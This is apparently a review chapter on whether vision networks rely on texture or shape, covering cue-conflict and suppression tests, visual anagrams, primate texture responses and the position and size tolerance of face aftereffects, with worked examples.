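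Shuffling the positions in a feature map leaves its Gram matrix exactly the same, but this is only roughly true of shuffling tiles cut from a photograph. Filters near the cuts take in pixels from two tiles that used to be apart, so their responses change. Units in deep layers also take in large parts of the image, so a Gram matrix from a layer whose units each cover a whole eye still contains information about how the parts of the eye fit together.

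Geirhos and colleagues suggest that texture may be enough to classify ImageNet photographs. They cite a finding by Gatys and colleagues that a linear classifier can do this from Gram matrices with hardly any loss of accuracy. This result is hard to interpret because deep Gram matrices could also contain a good deal of information about shape.

An older model, published by Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli in 2000, computes its statistics from fixed filters like those of V1 rather than from a trained network. *Functional Architecture for Processing Visual Texture in V4* (Fujita, 2019) describes the computation as a collection of products between the filters' outputs across scales, orientations and positions. For example, the product of the outputs of a coarse and a fine vertical filter is large along a sharp vertical edge, where both respond. Because the model also multiplies responses at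 neighbouring positions, shuffling single pixels changes its statistics much more than moving large pieces of the image does.

Either set of statistics can be used to make new pictures. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until their statistics match those of a photograph. The result has the photograph's texture in a new arrangement. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, judging by its title, concerns a mismatch between which textures are similar in these networks and which look similar to people, so the new texture may still look different from the original to a person.

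### What each manipulation keeps

Researchers have several ways to separate texture from shape, and none of them is clean.

| Manipulation | Mostly keeps | Mostly removes | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture synthesis | local statistics | positions of parts, outline | may look different to people |
| Texform | local texture, coarse form | clear contours, 3D shape | coarse form is still a cue |
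| Patch scrambling | contents of each tile | arrangement of tiles | new edges between tiles |
| Style transfer | outline and layout | original surface texture | new texture also covers the background |
| Blur | large forms | fine detail | softer contours |
| Grid distortion | continuity, most fine detail | geometry | stretched texture |
| Silhouette | outline | everything inside it | unfamiliar kind of picture |

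Texforms are synthetic pictures that keep the local texture and coarse form of an original, but people cannot name what they show. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* that people can still often tell whether a texform was made from an animal or an object, and whether that animal or object was big or small. If a unit responds to the texform of an animal, it does not need a recognisable animal to respond. But a texform of a face would presumably keep a pale oval with darker areas near the top, so a response to it would not show whether the unit detects texture or matches a blurred face template.

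Scrambling is a cruder method, and it also makes pictures more textured. *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* found that in the human brain, the early areas V1, V2 and V3 responded more to textured surfaces and scrambled objects, while the object area LO and the face area FFA responded more to smooth surfaces and intact objects. Added texture could also explain why a face unit responds less to shuffled tiles, because the cuts add edges that the original face did not have.

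Style transfer combines two photographs by adjusting a picture until its deep-layer responses resemble those for one photograph and its Gram matrices resemble those for the other. A cat photograph and a close-up of elephant skin produce a cat-shaped figure covered in elephant skin. Researchers call this a cue conflict because the shape and texture indicate different answers.

### Measuring preference with conflicting cues

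Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories of object. They asked ten people to choose the category they saw, and ran the same pictures through four convolutional networks. They had first checked that all four networks recognised the original objects and textures. The main score, shape bias, ignores every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

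The score was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network) and 17.2% for VGG-16. Networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but those pictures look unlike anything in the training set, so the researchers used style transfer to get closer to natural photographs.

They argued that the preference for texture came from the training data, because local cues are enough to do well on ImageNet. BagNets are networks in which each unit takes in at most a small square of the image. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the right category in its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. On a version of ImageNet in which every picture had the texture of a random painting, the 9-by-9 BagNet reached only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on that version had a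 shape bias of 81%.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, disputes this explanation and argues that the architecture is the cause. He trained small networks to separate squares filled with a grating from circles filled with dots, so either shape or texture was enough to tell them apart. When he swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture. However, a vision transformer and a network with no convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. The images were also only 28 pixels wide and came from just two categories, so the results may not extend to photographs.

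A more basic weakness of cue-conflict scores is that they depend on a ratio. Suppose that, on 100 pictures, a network gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 others. Its shape bias, the number of shape answers divided by the total of shape and texture answers, is 25%. If the experimenter damages its response to texture so that it gives 20 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 60 others, its shape bias rises to 50%, even though it is no better at recognizing shape.

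Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three further objections to the pictures and the procedure:

- The "texture" also contained colour, contours and pieces of silhouettes, so a texture answer may have come from local shape.
- Style transfer put the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave a network that adds up local evidence more texture to add up.
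- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to look for shape.

The scoring has drawn criticism too. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) for the point that the estimate can change with how valid, recognisable and well balanced the cues are, and with which labels count as answers. Balance matters because a faint outline under a vivid texture would make almost any observer seem to prefer texture. The choice of labels matters because ImageNet has many dog breeds but few kinds of some other things, so adding up the scores of all the breeds can give a different winner from taking the single highest score.

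*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) again found that networks were substantially more texture-biased than people. The bias shrank when the pictures included shading and attached shadows as well as the outline, and additional training on pictures with uninformative textures reduced it further. Faces have a lot of shading, and much of their form lies inside the outline, so a bias measured on objects with flat textures may overstate the bias for faces.

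### Measuring reliance by removing a cue

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information in ordinary photographs, rather than putting shape and texture in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each 224-pixel picture into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the tiles. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 photographs into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the untouched photographs.

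| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The fine shuffle did by far the most damage, and the researchers concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. Better training removed much of this dependence, though not in every architecture.

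The conclusion depends partly on how "local shape" is defined. Tiles in the 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, and those in the 3 by 3 grid about 75. The finer shuffle therefore breaks up patterns between these sizes, which include an ear or a wheel but also a zebra's stripes. Burgert and colleagues checked that shuffling left their two texture measures unchanged, but both measure fine variation and would not detect the loss of a coarse pattern. The coarse shuffle, which disrupts the overall layout, reduced the performance of the basic ResNet-50 about as much as the texture filter did.

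### Making the damage comparable

The larger problem is that a loss of accuracy depends both on how much the network needed the information and on how much of it the experimenter removed. Comparing a mild blur with a severe shuffling of tiles will make any network seem to rely on shape, and there is no natural scale for matching blur width to tile size.

Jiang and colleagues built such a scale, the Semantic Degradation Index. They first describe every clean photograph with fixed filters, applied to 21 regions of the picture. They then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories, and keep those combinations for all later pictures. In the resulting space, *z*ᵢ is the position of picture *i*, *μ*ₖ is the mean of category *k*, *n*ₖ is its number of pictures, and *μ* is the mean of them all. The spread between categories and the spread within them are

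*S*_B = Σₖ *n*ₖ |*μ*ₖ − *μ*|²  and  *S*_W = Σₖ Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ − *μ*ₖ|²

where the inner sum covers the pictures in category *k*. The separability *J* is *S*_B / *S*_W, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The index is

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(clean)

Suppose two cats lie at 1 and 3 on a line and two dogs at 7 and 9. The category means are 2 and 8, so *S*_B is 36, *S*_W is 4 and *J* is 9. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the dogs to 6 and 8, *S*_B falls to 16, *S*_W stays at 4 and *J* falls to 4. The index is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. By this measure, any other distortion that scores 0.56 reduces the separation between the categories equally.

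Jiang and colleagues blurred and distorted 800 photographs to many degrees and compared accuracy under blur and distortion where the index was similar. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur. They concluded that these networks rely more on texture, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

Besides introducing matching, Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffle with a smooth grid distortion, which leaves no cuts, and used Gaussian blur where Burgert and colleagues had mainly used the edge-preserving filter. Even before matching, at one representative strength of each manipulation, four of the five convolutional networks did worse under blur than under distortion. On average they kept 68.3% of their accuracy under blur and 72.3% under distortion. The new manipulations may therefore account for much of the reversal.

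Blur also removes some shape information along with texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, it left about 66% of the shape information, while the edge-preserving filter left about 80%. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore come from lost contours.

The index is also limited because it measures separability for one set of filters, and a network or a person may use information that those filters miss. The researchers fitted up to 512 components to only 800 pictures, which probably makes the clean categories look better separated than they are and could make harmless changes look damaging. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, which is some reassurance, but they do not solve the problem of the blurred contours. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the manipulations, models, photographs and filters they used.

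Current evidence suggests that older convolutional networks trained on objects need a good deal of local information, including fine texture and the shape of small parts. Which of these matters more depends on where the experimenter draws the line between them and how strong each manipulation is. Vision transformers generally kept more accuracy under both manipulations in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

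### Why the results need not contradict each other

Conflict tests measure whether a network prefers texture, while suppression tests measure whether it relies on texture, and a network can do one without the other. A hypothetical network might add up the evidence for each category and name the category with the most, provided that its total passes a threshold. In a photograph of a cat, fur contributes 3 points for "cat" and shape contributes 2. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network names "elephant", which shows a preference for texture.

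Removing the fur from the ordinary photograph leaves 2 points. If the threshold is 1.5, those points are enough and accuracy does not fall. If the threshold is 2.5, the network fails. Its preference is the same in both cases, but it relies on texture only when the threshold is 2.5.

Neither test determines whether the network is sensitive to the global arrangement of parts. The 2 points for shape could come from an ear, a paw and a tail that the network detects separately, wherever they appear in the image. Such a network could strongly prefer shape to texture and still classify an image as a cat when the tail is on the head. Sensitivity to arrangement is the most important property for faces, because a detector that counts eyes and mouths regardless of position would respond to a scrambled face.

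### Visual anagrams

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether vision models are sensitive to the arrangement of parts in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a network that uses only local evidence has almost the same evidence for each and should give the same answer for both.

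A network scores a point only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing succeeds on 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or about 1.2%. A network that always answered "wolf" would get the wolf right but the elephant wrong, and so score no point. Weakening its response to texture would not raise its score either, so this measure avoids the flaw in the shape-bias ratio.

Scores varied widely across 86 models, and the best came close to human level. ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. A transformer trained on category labels scored 23.61%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy that was trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.78%. Self-supervised transformers from the DINOv2 family also scored near the top. Training on pictures with the textures of paintings raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on this score. Across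 all the models, shape bias and this score correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other.

Although the pieces match, the seams between them differ, so a network might identify the object from the patterns where two pieces meet. BagNets, which can use these patterns but not long-range structure, scored between 1.38% and 5.5%, which makes that explanation unlikely. A low score is less conclusive than a high one, because the pictures look like paintings and a network may fail only because it performs poorly on that style.

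To find out how the successful models do it, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention, the mechanism through which the patches in a transformer exchange information. Letting each patch in a DINOv2 model receive information only from patches one or two steps away greatly reduced the score when they did this in the middle layers. Letting patches receive information only from distant patches made little difference. The transformer that had scored 23.61% depended less on distant patches.

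They also compared the models' responses to pairs of pictures. In every layer of ResNet-50, including the last, responses were more alike for pictures made of the same pieces than for pictures of the same category. In EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring transformer, shared pieces mattered most in the early layers, but by the last layers only the category mattered.

A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), separated what each patch represents from where it is. In the models that do well on anagrams, position information stays intact into the deeper layers, while long-range interactions change each patch's representation to reflect its surroundings. Removing the influence of the surroundings in the middle layers makes the score collapse. This suggests that a feature in the middle or late layers of such a model can depend on the whole arrangement even when it belongs to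 a single patch. The same has yet to be shown for faces, since the nine categories were ordinary objects and animals.

### Texture-like responses in the brain

Recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people cast doubt on the assumption that the primate brain recognises objects by their form, so comparing networks with the brain may not settle whether the networks rely on texture.

Sensitivity to texture statistics appears early in the visual pathway. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (Ziemba, Goris and colleagues, 2024) reports that in anaesthetised macaques this sensitivity is weak in V1 and substantial in V2, the next area along. Fujita found that neurons in V4, a later area, generally preferred higher-order texture statistics to simple orientation and spatial frequency.

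Jagadeesh and Gardner, in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, found that even the category-selective regions of the human brain did not distinguish natural pictures from scrambled ones with matching features, though these regions did distinguish one category from another. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to the arrangement of features, whereas people notice at once when the parts of an object are in the wrong places.

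*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* (2024) reports a related result from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, the last stage of the pathway for object recognition. The researchers varied the shape, texture and pose of objects independently. Neurons in this area carried information about both shape and texture, but texture was easier to read out. When the researchers used the neurons' responses to choose which of two objects matched a sample, the choices favored texture over shape about as strongly as networks' choices did. The paper suggests that people's preference for shape comes from later computations, perhaps outside this area.

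This changes what a good match between a network and the brain means. Long and Konkle (2018), in *The role of textural statistics vs. outer contours*, asked what makes AlexNet a good predictor of human brain responses to 120 pictures of big and small animals and objects. They ran texforms, silhouettes and phase-scrambled versions of the pictures through the network and measured how much of its predictive power each version accounted for. Texforms accounted for a substantial part. Silhouettes accounted for little in the early layers and matched the phase-scrambled pictures only in later layers, although people can recognise many objects from their outlines. Texforms also keep coarse form, so the result does not completely isolate texture.

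*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) starts from the observation that networks with better object recognition do not reliably predict brain responses better. It claims that networks match the brain because both carry texture-like information. That would explain the observation, since better recognition could come from information about form that the measured brain areas lack.

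A match between a model's face features and a face area of the brain is only weak evidence that the features don't depend on texture. The network in *A specialized face-processing network*, for example, matches a macaque face area, but in principle this could be because both are sensitive to texture, unless a test with scrambled or synthesised faces rules that out.

### Faces covered in fabric

*Representations of facial features and surface quality in monkey area TE* applied style transfer to faces. The researchers took nine photographs of monkey faces and nine of human faces, each set showing three individuals with three expressions. They made glossier and duller versions of each face, and a version with its texture replaced by fabric. They recorded from 426 neurons or small groups of neurons in the TE of three monkeys, which is part of the inferior temporal cortex, and ran the same pictures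 through seven networks.

Fabric had a much larger effect than gloss. Of the 426 units, 38 responded differently to the original, glossy and dull monkey faces. Adding the fabric faces raised the number to 90. For human faces, it rose from 42 to 92.

To compare the brain with the networks, the researchers grouped the pictures by expression, by individual and by surface, and measured how far apart the average responses of the groups were. They then scaled the three distances so that they added up to 1. The table shows the share due to surface for human faces, with fabric included.

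| | Standard ImageNet training | Training on painted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Vision transformer | 0.58 | – |

Surface was the largest component in all three monkeys, with shares of 0.44, 0.43 and 0.52, but its share was larger in every network. Training on painted pictures made little difference here, although it had greatly increased ResNet-50's shape bias. The monkeys and networks differed more on monkey faces, where expression was the largest component in two of the monkeys but surface was the largest in all four networks with standard training. Those two monkeys had electrodes at the front of TE and the third had them further back, which may explain why gloss mattered more in the third.

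The numbers do not show that networks identify faces by texture. A change from skin to fabric is far more drastic than a change from one person to another, so the comparison has the same problem of unequal changes as the suppression tests. Scaling makes the problem worse. If surface, expression and identity had distances of 3, 3 and 4, identity's share would be 0.4. Doubling the surface distance would cut that share to 4/13, or about 0.31, without bringing the individuals any closer together. When the researchers left fabric out, identity was the largest component for human faces in every network except AlexNet and perhaps one or two others (the paper says "most models").

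The fabric treatment also changed simple image statistics. It raised the median brightness of the monkey faces from 66 to 129 on the usual scale and made their colours less saturated. The researchers argue that these changes cannot explain the effect in the brain, because neurons responded similarly to shapes made of randomised face pixels with or without the fabric treatment. This is a sensible control for the neurons, but it doesn't rule out brightness as a factor in the networks' responses.

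### What these tests leave open for face recognition

All seven networks in that study had learned to name objects, and the researchers measured the layer that outputs scores for 1,000 object categories. Geirhos, Burgert, Jiang, Doshi and their colleagues also tested models on objects, apart from some medical and aerial pictures. Their results on texture preference, reliance and arrangement are therefore about object recognition, and do not establish how a network trained to tell people apart uses texture.

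These results may not carry over to other kinds of images. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture in different fields, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial images depended more on texture. Training on faces poses another problem. Every face has its eyes above its nose, so this arrangement doesn't distinguish one person from another, but small differences in spacing, contour and skin pattern do.

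Alignment makes the results of tile shuffling harder to interpret. Face recognition models usually receive aligned crops, so a model could learn to detect brow texture at one fixed position in the image. Shuffling the tiles would put something else there, and the model would fail. This failure could be mistaken for evidence that the model represents the arrangement of the face. Baek and colleagues found that face-selective units in an untrained network respond less to scrambled faces, but this result is open to a similar doubt, because scrambling moves every part and adds edges.

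A more informative test would shuffle the tiles of several photographs of Anna and Beth in the same way and compare the embeddings. If the shuffled pictures of Anna still lay closer to one another than to those of Beth, local information would be enough to tell these two apart. If they did not, the model might depend on the arrangement, or it might be unable to process such odd pictures. Drawing the same seams on unshuffled faces would show how much the seams contribute. Moving the intact face to another part of the frame would show how much depends on each part's absolute position, because the move preserves both texture and arrangement.

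## Changes of position and size

Psychologists have long moved and resized faces to find out where in the human visual system a response to faces arises. They usually measure aftereffects, the changes in how one picture looks after someone has stared at another, called the adaptor. Webster and MacLin showed in 1999 that after people look at a distorted face, a normal face looks distorted in the opposite direction.

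The usual explanation for face aftereffects is that neurons respond less after long stimulation. If the adaptor is a face squeezed towards the nose, the neurons that respond most to squeezed faces lose the most sensitivity, and a normal face then looks stretched. The aftereffect therefore depends on neurons that respond to both the adaptor and the test picture, so changing the test picture's position or size shows whether those neurons still respond despite the change.

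### The argument for a late stage

The argument has three premises:

- Each neuron in an early area such as V1 responds to one small patch of the retina, its receptive field, and to a limited range of spatial frequencies.
- Adaptation changes how the test face looks only through neurons that respond to both the adaptor and the test face.
- The aftereffect survives when the test face falls on another part of the retina, or has another size, and so stimulates mostly different early neurons.

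If all of this is true, at least part of the aftereffect arises in later areas, where neurons have larger receptive fields and tolerate changes of size. Rolls and Baylis (1986), in *Size and contrast have only small effects on the responses to faces*, reported this tolerance in recordings from face-selective neurons in the monkey superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain.

This conclusion is only about the stage of processing. An aftereffect that survives a change of position may not be specific to faces, because neurons in a late area could respond to many kinds of shapes.

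### Moving the test face

Webster and MacLeod (2011), in *Visual adaptation and face perception*, review a 2001 experiment by Leopold and colleagues, who computed an average face from 200 three-dimensional scans. For each of four people, they made an "anti-face" that differs from the average in the opposite way, so if a person's nose is wider than average, the anti-face has a narrower one. They also mixed each person's face with the average at an "identity strength" between 0% (the average) and 100% (the person's own face).

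Participants learned the four faces and then named mixtures that appeared for a fifth of a second. Without adaptation, their recognition threshold was an identity strength of 11%. After they looked at the matching anti-face for five seconds, the threshold fell by 12.5 percentage points, to just below zero. They now identified the average face, which contained nothing distinctive of anyone, as the matching person more than 60% of the time, against 25% by chance.

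To test the effect of position, the researchers kept the face still and had participants move their eyes, because moving the face abruptly created a distracting impression of motion. The face was 11.25 degrees of visual angle tall (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees). Participants looked at a point on the face's midline, then shifted their gaze to a point between its eyes just before the test. The aftereffect was nearly as strong after the largest shift of 6 degrees as with no shift.

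This design leaves two gaps. First, the face stayed in the same place on the screen, so an aftereffect tied to a location in the outside world would also have survived. Afraz and Cavanagh (2009), in *The gender-specific face aftereffect is based in retinotopic not spatiotopic coordinates*, provide evidence against that explanation, at least for judgments of gender. Second, 6 degrees is only about half the height of the face, so the adaptor and the test face still covered overlapping parts of the retina, though the test face's eyes fell where the adaptor's chin had been. Neurons with receptive fields of moderate size could have responded to both.

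Afraz and Cavanagh (2008), in *Retinotopy of the face aftereffect*, found a smaller tolerance to changes of position. They placed the adaptor 3 degrees to one side of where participants were looking and tested at several places around that point. The aftereffect fell to half its maximum when the test face was 5 degrees from the adaptor's location. When participants adapted to a face on one side and its anti-face on the other, the two sides developed opposite aftereffects at the same time. Placing four alternating faces and anti-faces around the centre greatly reduced the aftereffect everywhere, which suggests that the regions involved were too large to separate four neighbouring faces. They estimated that each region was 10 to 12 degrees across, much larger than a receptive field in V1 but smaller than the whole visual field.

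The length of adaptation also matters. Kovacs, Zimmer and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptation duration affects the spatial selectivity of facial aftereffects*, showed participants a female face, which made later faces look more masculine. After five seconds of adaptation, this effect was stronger when the later faces appeared in the same location than when they appeared on the opposite side of the visual field. After half a second, it was equally strong in both locations. The N170, an electrical brain response to faces, followed the same pattern. In a review, *Position specificity of adaptation-related face aftereffects*, Zimmer and Kovacs (2011) conclude that the aftereffect is usually largest where the adapting face appeared, and that a smaller part of it also occurs at other positions. They attribute the local part to earlier visual areas and the part that occurs elsewhere to later face-processing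 areas, especially the fusiform gyrus.

### Changing its size

In *The size-tuning of the face-distortion after-effect* (2001), Zhao and Chubb had participants adapt to a distorted face and then adjust a test face until it looked normal. The faces were about 3.7, 7.5 or 14.8 degrees tall, with each size one octave (a doubling) above the last. All nine combinations of adapting and test sizes produced an aftereffect, even when the sizes were two octaves apart. But the aftereffect was about twice as strong for faces of equal size as for faces one octave apart. Zhao and Chubb inferred that two groups of neurons contribute, one narrowly tuned for size and one broadly tuned.

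Simple arithmetic shows how much of the aftereffect the broadly tuned neurons could explain. Let the transfer ratio *T* be the aftereffect after the change of size divided by the aftereffect without it. Suppose that a late part of the aftereffect, with share *h* of the total, transfers completely, and that only a fraction *t* of the early part transfers. Then

*T* = *h* + *t*(1 − *h*), so *h* = (*T* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

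When half of the effect transfers (*T* = 0.5) and none of the early part does (*t* = 0), the late share is half. If a fifth of the early part transfers, the late share falls to 0.3/0.8, or about 38%. If half of the early part transfers, the late share is zero and early neurons can explain the whole effect. Partial transfer therefore supports a late stage only if the change of position or size was large enough to make *t* small.

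### How large a change is large enough?

The argument itself gives no minimum size, but the tuning of early neurons allows a rough estimate. Suppose that a filter's response falls off as a bell-shaped curve on an octave scale, and that its bandwidth *b* is the full width of the curve at half its peak. If the adaptor contains a pattern at the filter's preferred frequency, then after a size change of *d* octaves the same pattern produces this fraction of the peak response:

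*R* = 2^(−(2*d*/*b*)²)

Bandwidths of 1 to 1.5 octaves are common for neurons in V1 and for the Gabor filters that imitate them.

| Enlargement | Octaves | Response, bandwidth 1 octave | Response, bandwidth 1.5 octaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.38 | 67% | 84% |
| 2 times | 1 | 6% | 29% |
| 4 times | 2 | less than 0.01% | 0.7% |

A 30% enlargement leaves most of the response intact, so the same filters respond to both pictures. The two-octave condition in Zhao and Chubb's experiment is much stronger evidence for a late stage than a 30% change could be.

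In *The high-level basis of body adaptation*, Brooks, Clifford and colleagues (2018) tested how well a change of size removes the early contribution, using bodies rather than faces. Participants adapted to wide or thin bodies tilted 45 degrees one way, then judged bodies with the same or the opposite tilt. An aftereffect that follows the body would make the test body look thinner or wider at either tilt. An aftereffect fixed to the retina would change the apparent height of a body with the opposite tilt, counteracting the first effect.

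When the adaptor and test bodies were the same size, 58% of the aftereffect transferred across the change of tilt. In a new group of participants, who saw test bodies at random heights between 50% and 100% of the adaptor's height, 80% transferred. If the early part of the aftereffect is equally strong in both tilts and changes only in direction, its share of the aftereffect is (1 − *T*)/2, where *T* is the fraction that transferred. This share is 21% for equal sizes and 10% for varied sizes, so varying the size about halved it. Many of the random heights were close to the adaptor's, and a minimum difference of one octave might have reduced the early part further.

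### Aftereffects from three dots

An aftereffect that survives a change of size may still depend little on the details of a face. In *Face Distortion Aftereffects Evoked by Featureless First-Order Stimulus Configurations*, Vakli, Németh and colleagues (2012) used an adaptor made of three white dots in a grey oval, two in place of the eyes and one in place of the mouth. The dots were 2.1 degrees apart in one version and 3.9 degrees apart in the other. Participants looked at the dots for four seconds, then judged whether photographs of three film stars looked contracted or expanded. They answered "contracted" more often after the widely spaced dots than after the closely spaced ones.

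The aftereffect also occurred when the dot patterns were 30% larger than the faces, with no significant loss of strength. Vakli and colleagues take this tolerance as a sign of high-level processing. But if the normal spacing in the test faces was about 3 degrees, neurons that simply responded to distances on the retina would have produced an aftereffect in the same direction. A 30% enlargement turns spacings of 2.1 and 3.9 degrees into 2.7 and 5.1, so one adaptor was still narrower than normal and the other still wider. Only an enlargement of more than about 43% would have made the narrow spacing wider than normal.

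Vakli and colleagues have other evidence for their interpretation. Black dots worked as well as white ones, and turning the pattern upside down eliminated the aftereffect even though it preserved all the distances. Distance alone cannot explain the result, though inversion also moved the dots away from where the eyes and mouth later appeared. The researchers acknowledge that neurons that respond to shapes in general may have contributed.

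### Early adaptation with late effects

A further objection is that an aftereffect can show up in judgments of faces even when the adaptation took place at a much earlier stage of visual processing. In *On the hierarchical inheritance of aftereffects in the visual system*, the faces differed in expression only through the shape of the mouth. Adapting to a happy face made a neutral one look sad, and the researchers could predict the size of this effect from how much the apparent tilt of a simple mouth-like line changed. Both effects had the same tuning for spatial frequency, so the researchers traced them to neurons in V1 that respond to orientation. May and Zhaoping (2019), in *Face perception inherits low-level binocular adaptation*, also report that adaptation at an early stage carries over into the perception of faces.

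Adaptation inherited from early visual areas explains the part of a face aftereffect that is confined to the adapted location well. It explains the part that survives a large change of position less well, because V1 neurons that adapted to a mouth in one place do not respond to a mouth several degrees away. The human evidence as a whole supports a contribution from later visual areas, but a shift of a few degrees or a 30% change in size is too small to isolate it.

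### Why the argument weakens in a network

An ordinary image network has no aftereffects, because once it is trained, its response to a picture doesn't depend on the pictures that came before. A researcher can add adaptation by subtracting part of each unit's recent activity from its current response. Suppose one unit prefers wide faces and another prefers narrow ones. A narrow face, shown first as the adaptor, produces responses of 2 and 8, and a normal face would otherwise produce 5 in both. Subtracting half of each unit's earlier response leaves 5 − 1 = 4 and 5 − 4 = 1 for the normal face, so the network now represents it as wide.

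The researcher's choice of how to store the suppression determines whether this aftereffect transfers to a new position. If every position in a channel has its own record of recent activity, units at the new position have not adapted, so their responses do not change. If the whole channel shares one record, the aftereffect transfers completely, even in the first layer. The experiment can show that a proposed form of adaptation is enough to reproduce human results, but it cannot show where in the network faces are processed, because the researcher has decided where adaptation happens.

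There is also little need for the indirect method in a vision model, because the researcher can present the moved or resized face and measure every unit's response directly. The rest of the argument made for humans, that tolerance to such changes indicates a high-level feature, depends on early processing being local.

In the early layers of a convolutional network, each unit responds to a small part of the image, but a channel applies the same filter at every position. If a researcher averages a channel over all its positions, even a first-layer filter for horizontal bars has almost the same response wherever the bars are. Tolerance to position in this average is therefore very weak evidence about whether a feature is low-level or high-level.

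### A worked example of position

Consider a strip of eight cells across the eyes of a face on a mid-grey background. The background has the value 0, a dark eye −2, and the light bridge of the nose +1, so the face is the sequence −2, +1, −2 in cells 3 to 5. Three hypothetical units respond to this strip:

- The fixed template multiplies each cell by the value that the standard face has there and adds up the products. A negative total counts as zero.
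- The energy unit squares every cell and adds up the squares. It is a simple stand-in for a unit that sums filter energy over the whole image.
- The sliding template tries the face pattern at every position and keeps the best match, much as a convolution followed by a maximum over positions would.

| Picture | Fixed template | Energy unit | Sliding template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face in cells 3 to 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
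| Face one cell to the right | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Face two cells to the right | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Face three cells to the right | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Parts shuffled in place (−2, −2, +1) | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Moving the face rules out the fixed template, but only shuffling distinguishes the sliding template, which depends on arrangement, from the energy unit, which does not.

The fixed template also recovers at a shift of two cells, because one eye then falls where the other used to be. Testing only that distance would make the template look partly tolerant of shifts, so it is better to test several distances.

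### A worked example of size

The energy unit also tolerates changes in size. In the table of filter responses, enlarging a single grating by 30% reduces the response of a filter with a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves by only 16%. The loss is smaller for photographs because they contain many frequencies. When amplitude is proportional to 1/frequency, every octave contains about the same energy, and as enlargement moves one pattern out of the filter's range, it moves another in.

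The enlarged face also covers 1.3² = 1.69 times the area. A unit whose average response was 8 to faces and 2 to objects would respond at about 13.5 and 3.4. Its selectivity index would still be 0.6, because enlarging both sets of pictures multiplies both averages by the same number. Pooled texture can therefore give perfect size tolerance on the usual measure.

A fixed template may also tolerate a small change of size if it is blurred, so such a change rules out only sharp templates. If the eyes are 20 pixels from the midline of the face, a 30% enlargement moves them 6 pixels further out. If the eye and its counterpart in the template are both blobs with a Gaussian profile of width *σ*, a shift of *d* pixels reduces their match to exp(−*d*²/4*σ*²) of its original value. For the 6-pixel shift, the match falls to 37% at a width of 3 pixels, but only to 91% at a width of 10.

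### Tolerance in trained networks

Baek and colleagues attribute convolutional networks' tolerance of changes in position and size mostly to convolution, pooling (which combines neighbouring responses) and the stack of layers. These are parts of the network's design and do not depend on what it has learned.

However, this design does not make individual units tolerant to shifts. In AlexNet, neighbouring positions in the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart in the input, and each unit covers a square 163 pixels wide. If a face moves 16 pixels to the right, the pattern of responses moves one position to the right, so the central unit now gives the response that its left-hand neighbour gave before, apart from edge effects. A unit is therefore tolerant to a shift only as far as its neighbours in the same channel also respond to the standard face.

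Shifts that are not multiples of 16 pixels can change the responses in a different way, because a layer that keeps only every second position may keep a narrow peak in one picture and drop it after a one-pixel shift. Pooling reduces this problem but does not always remove it.

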